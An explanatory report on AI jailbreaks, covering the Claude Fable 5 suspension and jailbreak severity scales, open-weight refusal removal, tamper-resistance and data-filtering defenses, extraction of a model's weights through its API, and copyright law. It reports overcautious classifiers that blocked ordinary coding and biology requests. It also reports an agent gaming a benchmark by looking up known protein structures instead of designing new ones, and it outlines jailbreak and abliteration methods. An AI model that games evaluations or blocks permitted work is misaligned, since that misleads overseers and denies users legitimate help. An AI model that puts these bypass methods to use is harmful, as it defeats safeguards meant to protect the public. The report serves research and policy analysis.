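Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the guardrails would normally block but that is very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks only one dangerous behaviour, so it is less useful to an attacker. A universal jailbreak is the most serious kind, because it unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks in its models and some narrow harmful ones.

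### The safety margin

Minor jailbreaks exist because Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin.

Suppose a classifier scores the risk of each request from 0 to 100, and every harmful request should score at least 60. If the company blocks scores of 60 and above, an attacker whose wording lowers any score by 15 points can get help with requests that should score as high as 74. If the company blocks scores of 40 and above, the same wording works only for requests that should score 54 or less, all of which are harmless. To get help with a harmful request, the attacker would need to lower its score by more than 20 points. But the lower threshold also blocks every honest customer whose request should score between 40 and 59.

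Anthropic made the margin for Claude Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model. In a follow-up post, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. It prohibits requests that help attackers much more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use" requests, which include penetration testing and writing exploits, until it can better limit them to people it trusts. "Low-risk dual use" requests include scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic isn't very worried about these but still blocks a large fraction of them, and they make up much of the margin. The last category is benign work such as debugging, where any block is probably a false alarm.

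Finding flaws in software falls into two of these categories. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find the flaws that other widely available models can find, because defenders need to repair them, but not the flaws that only Fable 5 can find. A classifier cannot determine from a request to check some code how well hidden the flaws are, which is a good reason for a wide margin.

When a classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the customer and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Many customers disliked this. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, said the reaction was almost entirely negative, according to the Turkish news report *Claude Fable 5'in güvenlik korumalarının kırıldığı iddia edildi*. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability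 limits on Claude Fable 5*).

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Less than 48 hours later, an anonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have bypassed its guardrails, according to Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026). Pliny said the most effective method was to split a request into harmless-looking pieces.

Researchers at Amazon had also found a way past the guardrails. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws.

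The report reached the US government. Ben Hayum writes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, that officials also heard of jailbreaks by several other companies. Officials then asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, according to a Politico account relayed by the computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение in *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*.

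On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern and covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not check nationality, it shut off both models for everyone. In a piece with the same title, the programmer Willison (2026) reports that he was sending the model a short test message every minute and lost access at 9:59 pm.

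Fable 5 had been available for three days. CNAS says the government had never before used export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, blames Pliny's post for the suspension. Anthropic and CNAS both trace the suspension to the Amazon report. They are probably right, since both had more reason to know and Hall cites no evidence that the post caused it.

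While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise Amazon's technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it does not measure how well the classifier handles other ways of asking for the same thing.

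The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Within days, some users complained that it handled fewer coding tasks than before and refused basic questions about biology, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

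### Was the Amazon jailbreak dangerous?

The government has said little publicly about why it acted. CNAS reports that the administration described the source of the jailbreak as a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials presumably worried that people who got past Fable 5's guardrails could use the hacking ability it shares with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release.

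Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had given nobody a new capability. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. Kimi K2.7 is open-source, so an attacker could keep using it whatever happened to Fable 5. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no leading company could release a new one.

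These tests are good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained were harmless, but weaker evidence that the technique is. Anthropic had described the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known, and a technique that finds easy flaws might also find hard ones in other code. A tester could rule this out only by using the technique on difficult code and comparing the results with those of an unrestricted Mythos 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos but has not described such a test.

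The exploit also casts doubt on Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak stayed inside the safety margin, because Anthropic classes writing exploits as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 is supposed to block. The jailbreak was minor in the sense that weaker models could do the same, but the model did not stick to low-risk tasks.

Some outsiders criticised both the government and the company. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine called the jailbreak trivial and the government's response outsized, but admitted that it knew few of the specifics. It also accused Anthropic of using the episode to write rules for the whole industry, and pointed out that Amodei had himself encouraged comparisons between Mythos and a cyber-weapon. DeepLearning.AI objected mainly to the lack of a predictable process, and disclosed that its founder sits on Amazon's board.

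A more serious jailbreak attracted much less attention. According to CNAS, Anthropic disclosed in its launch documents for Fable 5 that AISI had developed a jailbreak that worked in single exchanges within hours, and had extended it to long agentic tasks within days. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if AISI's technique worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal. Even so, a jailbreak that lasts through a long task is more useful to an attacker than one that gets the model to find a few known bugs.

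Nobody appears to have published a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 since its return, although testers have found them for other leading models.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic published its draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, in July and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Two of its four axes are the scores mentioned earlier, for how easily an attacker can obtain a technique and how easily they can use it.

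| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools she already has | Existing tools do the same, or she needs expertise to pick out the good answers | The answers match an expert's work or greatly speed it up |
| Breadth | How many hacking tasks the same technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
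| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is automatically rated level 0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

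The calculated level is a minimum, which an assessor can raise if they think the formula understates the danger. For example, a narrow and unreliable technique could justify a higher level if it uncovered a single critical flaw in software that millions of people use.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool that a huge number of programs used. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers take over many of the affected machines. In Anthropic's hypothetical, if someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe, because it would have given an attacker a way into systems that nobody yet knew how to defend. A jailbreak that gets the same answer from a model today scores zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

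Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. That system's base score rates the flaw itself and stays the same over time, so Log4Shell still has the maximum base score of 10. This suits a team deciding which unpatched machine is most exposed. Anthropic's scale instead measures how much worse off the world is because one particular model gave the answer.

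### Measuring gain against other models

If the aim is to decide whether to recall a model, Anthropic is right to compare it with the alternatives. Fable 5's customers lost almost three weeks of use while it was offline. If an attacker could do the same work with Kimi K2.7, the recall improved safety very little. A scale that ignored alternatives would also give high scores to jailbreaks that reveal what anyone can find with a search engine, and security teams would waste time on them.

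However, the comparison has to cover more than a single answer, because models that perform similarly on one step of a cyberattack can differ greatly over the whole attack. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete a 50-step attack like the one described earlier without a retry about 0.5% of the time, compared with about 61% for a model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time. Anthropic reported which models could reproduce Amazon's results, but not how often they succeeded or how much each attempt cost.

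CNAS proposes its own scale, which handles this better. One of its four axes is depth, which separates a jailbreak that works for one exchange from one that works throughout a conversation or a long task. AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 would score much higher on depth after the days of extra work than after the first few hours. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth.

A moving baseline also hides gradual gains. Suppose each new model is 10% better at hacking than the best one before it, and someone jailbreaks each one soon after release. Each gain is small, so no jailbreak gets a high score. After eight models, though, attackers have a tool more than twice as capable as the one they started with. An assessor could catch this by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, such as the start of the previous year.

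A company's score also depends on how careful its competitors are. FAR.AI, which found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models in its test, argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the whole field's security depends greatly on its weakest models. Anthropic measures gain against "publicly deployed resources", which could include a competitor's model that attackers have already jailbroken. If it does, one company's weak guardrails make a jailbreak of another company's model look less serious. This did not matter in the Amazon case because, according to Anthropic, the other models found the flaws without a jailbreak.

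The formula in *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the security company 0DIN, gives 25% of the score to the share of companies affected, 15% to the share of models, 30% to the range of subjects the technique works on, and 30% to the quality of the answers. A jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and gives answers of 80% quality scores 6.95 out of 10. The score is the same whether the answers are new to attackers or available in any library, so 0DIN's scale is better for judging how well guardrails work, while Anthropic's is better for judging how much harm a failure can do.

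On the first question, Amazon's researchers clearly beat the guardrails, because they got answers Anthropic meant to block. On the second, the evidence so far favours Anthropic.

### Whether small failures add up

Before the suspension, 0DIN tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and 11 worked on the first day. The same catalogue had produced 91 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Hall treats the 11 as a minimum because the shutdown cut testing short. The drop is encouraging, but a developer can train its guardrails against known techniques, so the test is weak evidence of how well Fable 5 resists new ones. 0DIN, which sells a tool for this kind of testing, also did not report how harmful the 11 jailbreaks were.

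If the risks add, many small failures can equal a large one. If "several times as serious" means five times, 25 jailbreaks at level 1 carry as much risk as one at level 3. Anthropic scores each jailbreak when someone reports it, and a team that sees 25 low scores may never treat them as urgent.

Jailbreaks can also be more dangerous in combination. An attacker might use one to find a flaw, a second to write the exploit and a third to hide her tracks. Each scores low for breadth, but together they cover most of an attack. Anthropic lets an assessor raise the level of a jailbreak that combines with others still open. But the assessor has to notice the connection, and the researchers who report jailbreaks usually don't know about each other's work.

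Jailbreaks that stay inside the safety margin are less worrying. If each one unblocks only something a weaker model does just as well, even 100 of them give an attacker little that the weaker model doesn't already offer, and using them is slower. The exception is Pliny's approach, in which the pieces look harmless and only the combined answer is dangerous. Each piece would score zero on its own, so an assessor has to compare the combined answer with what other models can produce.

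### Who should do the scoring

Developers grade most jailbreaks of their own models, often by rules they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that this gives developers a reason to score jailbreaks low, because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers before release. He says the developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and set their own timetables for fixes.

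A published scale makes it harder to change the rules to suit the result, and the ban on lowering a level removes one form of bias. But the developer can still choose low scores on the axes before anyone adds them up. The capability gain score matters most, since a zero ends the assessment. It also requires the most judgement, because someone has to decide which other models to test, how many attempts to give them and how similar an answer must be to count as the same. Anthropic could reduce suspicion of biased scoring by publishing those details and letting an independent tester repeat the comparison.

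Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise the terms of Anthropic's programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5, which anyone can join through the bug-reporting company HackerOne. Researchers do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement, can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks. Participants in Anthropic's separate bounty for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks cannot disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been fixed. Anthropic does not appear to have published any results from the HackerOne programme, so outsiders cannot yet see how Anthropic scores real reports.

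Some jailbreak reports may never get a score. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

CNAS wants two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to reproduce and assess reported jailbreaks. They could compare models from several companies and would have no product to protect. But the government isn't neutral towards Anthropic either. In February, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to provide a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

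The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has proposed a common scale very similar to Anthropic's. It scores four components from zero to three and treats capability gain as the most important. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum stresses that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and advises against relying on the scale yet. A common scale would let outsiders compare companies, but it would not determine who assigns the scores.

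Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give that job to an independent clearinghouse. It would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company at once, and publish figures on how severe the jailbreaks were and how long repairs took. Software security has had a coordinating body of this kind, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC, but AI companies can still choose whether to respond.

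## Model weights in the user's hands

Anthropic could block Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 with a new classifier because every request passed through its own servers. Moonshot AI could not have done the same for Kimi K2.7, because people had already downloaded the weights. It could have published a safer version, but anyone who preferred the old one could have kept using it.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up its account checks, classifiers and logs, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can retrain it to behave differently. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI, adds that a developer can withdraw a hosted model, but nobody can recall published weights.

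The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people own, so many customers use them through hosting companies, which can add filters and close accounts. But each company's measures apply only to its own customers, and anyone it turns away can rent a machine and run the same weights.

Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

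### Why trained refusals come off

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge body of text. The developer then trains it much more briefly to answer questions and to refuse some of them. This later training changes what the model does with its knowledge but removes little of it. An outsider who wants forbidden answers about weapons therefore only has to undo the model's tendency to refuse, not teach it about weapons.

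She can do this by fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. She can also edit the weights directly, a technique called abliteration. Young (2026) explains in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that refusal in many chat models depends largely on a single pattern in the model's internal activity. Suppressing that pattern stops most refusals and leaves other behaviour mostly intact.

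Neither method has ever cost much. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, including its largest version, with one graphics processor and less than $200. In early 2026, researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and other institutions did much the same to Kimi K2.5, then the strongest open-weight language model. They spent less than $500 on computing, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* A news digest, *Automated draft from LLL*, reports that one red-teamer cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% in about ten hours while preserving its core capabilities.

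FAR.AI estimated that an attacker would need more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for the best-defended hosted models, and the provider could then patch it. An altered copy of Kimi K2.5, by contrast, works for as long as someone keeps the file. If a copy costs $500 to make and 1,000 people download it, the cost of making it is 50 cents per person.

Newer models are not reliably harder to alter. Young compared five pairs of older and newer releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. He ran the same automated search on each model and counted how many of 972 harmful prompts the altered version still refused. With the established kind of edit, the share of refusals that survived was between 1 percentage point lower and 37 points higher in the newer release than in the older one. With a more recent method, the difference ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher.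 Only one of the increases, in the OLMo pair, was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. The search was short, so a patient attacker might remove more refusals than Young did.

A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may still be bad at carrying them out. In one experiment that Young cites, an edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Removing the guardrail gives an attacker whatever ability the model already had, which matters more as open-weight models improve. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

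### Copies that nobody can recall

Most people who use an altered model download one that someone else altered. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts these models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, at least 1,055 accounts published 3,471 models with their guardrails removed. Other users published 8,164 copies of these, compressed to run on ordinary computers. The counts are approximate because 10a Labs found the models by keyword and had an AI model classify them.

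The work used to require some knowledge of how a model operates internally, but in November 2025 people began using a new tool that automates it. Producers published about 89 altered originals a month before the tool and about 338 a month afterwards.

Public evidence is patchy on how soon after release the first altered version of a major model appears. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) reported in February that its researchers had removed the model's guardrails without making its answers worse. The delay for R1 was therefore under six weeks, and others may have been faster. 10a Labs found one account that used the automated tool on models from 72 families in 79 days. At that rate, the delay depends mainly on how soon someone runs the tool.

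Taking down an altered model does little once others have copied it. One account that had published 936 of the compressed copies, 11% of the total, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. This did not affect the copies on other accounts and sites, or those people had already saved.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an altered model. It classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, while the rest could serve honest or harmful purposes. The number of new applications began to rise quickly in mid-2025, months before the automated tool appeared, as software for installing models on a home computer matured. Application makers already had plenty of altered models to choose from, and seem to have been waiting for ones that were easy to install.

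### What people gain from open weights

The strongest argument against publishing a model's weights is that the developer can't take the model back if it later discovers a dangerous ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that open-weight models spread irreversibly, but credits them with decentralising power and making safety research possible.

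Publishing weights helps research. Young could compare ten models only because he had their weights, and outsiders learn little about what goes on inside a model from a chat window. But this supports publishing some models, not all of them. A developer could give vetted researchers access to the most dangerous ones, though it would then decide who gets to examine its work.

The same answer doesn't work for customers who want independence from a provider. A shutdown like Fable 5's would not have affected a company that ran an open-weight model on its own machines. The company would also have kept its data private and avoided the price changes that upset Claude Code users. These customers are safe from a shutdown because the developer can't recall the weights, and a developer that could switch off every dangerous copy could also switch off theirs.

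As with jailbreaks, the harm from a release depends on what people can already get elsewhere, so the argument from irreversibility is much stronger for the first open model with a new dangerous ability. The Singapore Consensus says developers should judge such a model by what it could do after malicious fine-tuning. A test of the model as released would count refusals that fine-tuning may remove within weeks.

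A developer could also offer a model through its servers first and publish the weights later. That would give defenders some months to fix the flaws the model can find, and the developer would learn how people try to misuse the model while still able to respond.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make refusals survive when someone else holds the weights. The best-known attempt is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model to be harmful, measures how harmful the result would be, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. SEAM, a later method, is designed to arrange the weights so that harmful fine-tuning also ruins the model's general ability.

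Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that Xiangyu Qi and colleagues later showed that an attacker could get past TAR and a similar defence with minor changes to the fine-tuning settings. The developer had trained the model against the attacks it anticipated, but slightly different ones still worked.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, questioned a more basic assumption behind TAR and SEAM, that an attacker needs to fine-tune the model. She may not need to, because the model already has much of the harmful knowledge. The researchers applied each defence to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (weights) and then used abliteration, which involves no further training. On one set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from 13% to 85% for the ordinary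 model, from 2% to 73% for SEAM, and from 5% to 26% for TAR.

In these figures, a request counts as successful if any of 96 variants of the edit worked, so they overstate what an attacker would get from a single altered copy. With one variant chosen in advance, 58% of requests succeeded against SEAM and 6% against TAR. TAR's lead is less certain on another set of requests, HarmBench, where the paper reports TAR's failure rate as 33% in one table and 77% in another, although it describes the search as the same in both. Kuo and colleagues also found that the defences generally made the models worse at following ordinary instructions.

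Training can help against an attack the developer expects. Young cites a defence built specifically against one form of abliteration, which cut the attack's success on a small Llama model from 53% to 10%. But a developer has to publish the defence along with the weights, and attackers can then study it for years without interruption. The defence would need to anticipate their methods, whereas the operator of a hosted model can update its classifiers every day as new methods appear.

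### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer can instead try to keep a model from learning dangerous information by filtering it out of the pretraining text. An attacker who removes the model's refusals then still has to train it on the missing information.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out biology text that could help someone make weapons, then trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models did as well as usual on general tests but badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Methods applied after pretraining had struggled to survive more than a few dozen steps.

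Three hundred million tokens is about as much text as 2,300 novels. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that fine-tuning on that much text would take about ten hours on a single high-end chip and cost about $50 at current prices. They conclude that an attacker could reverse the filtering for under $100. A University of Oxford press release quotes Casper as saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is consistent with the attacks he and his colleagues tried, but it is too strong as a general claim.

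The $100 figure applies only to an attacker who already has suitable training text, and collecting that text may be harder than paying for the chip. Filtering therefore helps most when the dangerous material is scarce. If an attacker can find a document and paste it into the prompt, filtering helps less, because the filtered model can still use information in the prompt.

Filtering also has to remove the right text. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), describes using a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This cut the models' margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% and preserved their useful abilities. For example, if guessing would score 25% and an unfiltered model scored 55%, a filtered one would score about 45%.

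Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, studied models that process proteins instead of text. Scientists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some filter viral data out of the training data for safety. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins.

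The filter worked selectively. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the excluded proteins, which restored almost all the lost ability. Restoring the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one chip and cost $47 to $79. In its October 2026 summary, AISI calls filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

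The cost rose with model size. At the same prices, restoring a model with 650 million parameters would cost about $15. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested would cost about $8,000. That might deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and tried only one kind of attack, so a cheaper one may exist. They also measured how well the models predict proteins, not how much they would help someone cause harm.

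An attacker may not need much expertise either. Kamile Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's Claude Code to retrain Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Righetti and colleagues report that this took a weekend in March 2026 and about $760, and that Claude never refused. The retrained model was clearly better on the sequences it had trained on, but its improvement on viruses held back for testing was smaller and could have been due to chance. Lukosiute could also use published code that earlier researchers lacked, so the experiment does not show how much of the saving in time and money came from Claude. It also does not show that Evo 2 has become dangerous, since other public models already do better at some of the same tasks.

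### How well withheld weights stay secret

A developer can avoid these problems by not publishing the weights, if it can keep them secret. In February 2023, Meta released its LLaMA models only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them. Meta had sent copies to many people it could not supervise, so keeping the weights secret depended on the least careful of them. Anthropic depended on the partners on its Mythos list in the same way. A company that runs the model only on its own servers has to trust fewer people.

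An outsider can nevertheless calculate a few of a hosted model's weights from its answers. The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a large table of weights, which gives one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. If the list has 2,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, every set of 100,000 scores is a mixture of the same 2,000 patterns. An outsider who collects enough sets of scores can count the patterns to find the length of the list, and can then work out the table itself, apart from an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

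Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this to two small OpenAI models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They recovered the last layer of each for under $20 and found that their internal lists had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They also found the length of the list in the much more popular GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. In response, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to limit the information about scores that the attack relied on.

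Carlini and colleagues showed that a customer can recover one layer of a model's weights through its API, but the same calculation doesn't recover the layers beneath, so it isn't enough to copy the model. A rival that wants the model's abilities would learn more from distillation, which doesn't require any of the original weights.

### Rebuilding a withheld tool

If a tool's design is public, an outsider may be able to rebuild it without its weights. Makers of biological AI tools often publish a paper about a tool even when they keep the tool private. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) recommend tiered limits on access to the riskier tools, partly so that someone can oversee their use. These limits protect little if outsiders can rebuild a tool from its published description.

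AISI and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested this in October 2026 by asking four AI models to rebuild three tools (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026, *ReproBAIT*). Each model worked as a coding agent without internet access and had 12 hours on one modest graphics processor. The researchers supplied the training data and either the tool's full paper or only its abstract. They scored each rebuilt tool on one measure, as a percentage of the original's score.

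| Tool | Can the public get the original? | Average score by agent, full paper | Average score by agent, abstract only | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed tool for designing molecules | No | 99–101% | 101–102% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | Yes | 77–110% | 68–101% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which designs protein structures | Yes | No clear reproduction | No clear reproduction | $31.24 |

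The agents matched the withheld tool's score for about the price of a lunch, and they did no better with the full paper than with the abstract. But this tool was the simplest of the three. Its score was the share of generated molecules that are chemically valid, so an agent could reach 100% without generating useful molecules or matching the tool in other respects.

On RFdiffusion3, the hardest tool, GPT-5.6 Sol built a program that looked up known protein structures instead of designing new ones, and so appeared to score about 100%. No other agent averaged more than 23%. The original developers' training code scored zero under the same limits, so the 12-hour limit may have been too short.

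Some agents may also have remembered the published tools from training. An AI judge found clear or suggestive signs of this in 17 of the 24 attempts on ProteinMPNN, but in only 3 of the 24 on the withheld tool. Memory is therefore less likely to explain the result for the withheld tool, though this is only one result for one simple tool.

Guardrails on coding agents could make it harder to rebuild the withheld tool. Muthupandiyan and colleagues tried to include Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task. But two of the four agents that accepted, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, have open weights, and both matched the withheld tool. If their developers trained later versions to refuse, outsiders could keep using the old ones.

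The agents also had the training data, which an outsider might lack. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, the tool that made protein structure prediction practical, could now cost as little as $50,000 to train. The public database it was trained on took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion. A developer that wants to limit who has a tool may therefore do better to guard its data than its code. It is mostly too late to do this for proteins, because the data are already public, but laboratories that produce new data on dangerous viruses can still decide who gets those data.

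## What US copyright law counts as circumvention

Section 1201 of the DMCA lets a company sue people who get past its restrictions, as Irdeto sued voices38 over Denuvo. Congress passed the law in 1998 to protect films, music and other works that had become easy to copy perfectly and send around the world. AI companies mostly restrict their models for other reasons, such as safety, price and competition, so Section 1201 covers some of their restrictions but does not cover many others.

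A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each tool supplied, even if the plaintiff proves no loss. Someone who sold a cracking tool to 1,000 people could owe up to $2.5 million. Anyone who breaks the law wilfully and for profit can also go to prison.

### What a company has to prove

The company needs a work that copyright protects. Copyright covers computer code, text, images and music, but not facts, ideas or methods.

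A circumvention claim also requires a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to the copyrighted work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives the statutory definition, under which the measure, in its ordinary operation, must require "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A password easily meets this definition.

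A weak measure can still "effectively" control access. In the film studios' lawsuit over DeCSS, the court rejected the argument that the DVD lock was too weak to count. But the measure must block access to the work. The printer maker Lexmark sued a company whose chips let Lexmark printers accept rival cartridges. An appeals court found in 2004 that Lexmark's cartridge check did not control access to the printer's program, because anyone who bought the printer could read the program directly from its memory.

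Finally, the defendant must have circumvented the measure without the copyright owner's authority. Circumventing means descrambling or decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure.

The company may not have to prove that anyone infringed its copyright. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers California held that a person can violate Section 1201 without infringing, although another appeals court had earlier required a link between the circumvention and infringement. Courts also disagree about whether fair use, which allows some copying without permission for purposes such as criticism and research, is a defense to a circumvention claim. According to McCarthy, in *Relitigating hiQ Labs and Scraping Through the Lens of DMCA 1201 Anti-Circumvention*, it may not be in some parts of the country.

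### Access controls, copy controls and tools

Lawyers use "access control" more narrowly than AI companies do. In Section 1201, it means a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, so a check on who may use a service does not automatically qualify. A copy control protects the copyright owner's exclusive rights, for instance by stopping a listener from saving a song she is allowed to play. The U.S. Copyright Office's short guide, *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026), explains that the law protects the two differently.

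| Type of measure | Is it illegal to circumvent it? | Is it illegal to supply tools for doing so? |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Yes | Yes |
| Copy control | No, though the copying may infringe copyright | Yes |

One measure can do both jobs, as the lock on DVDs does.

The bans on supplying tools cover anything designed or marketed mainly for circumvention, or with little other commercial use. The film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* under one of these bans for posting DeCSS on its website. The courts ordered the magazine to remove the program and to stop linking to other copies. A company can use these bans to slow the spread of a circumvention method by suing the few people who publish a tool instead of the many who use it.

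### Exceptions

The permanent exceptions include those for interoperability and security testing. The interoperability exception lets a person who has lawfully obtained a program circumvent its access controls to learn what another, independently written program needs to work with it. She may also share what she learns for that purpose. The security testing exception requires permission from whoever owns or operates the computer, so it does not cover a researcher who tests a hosted model without the provider's permission.

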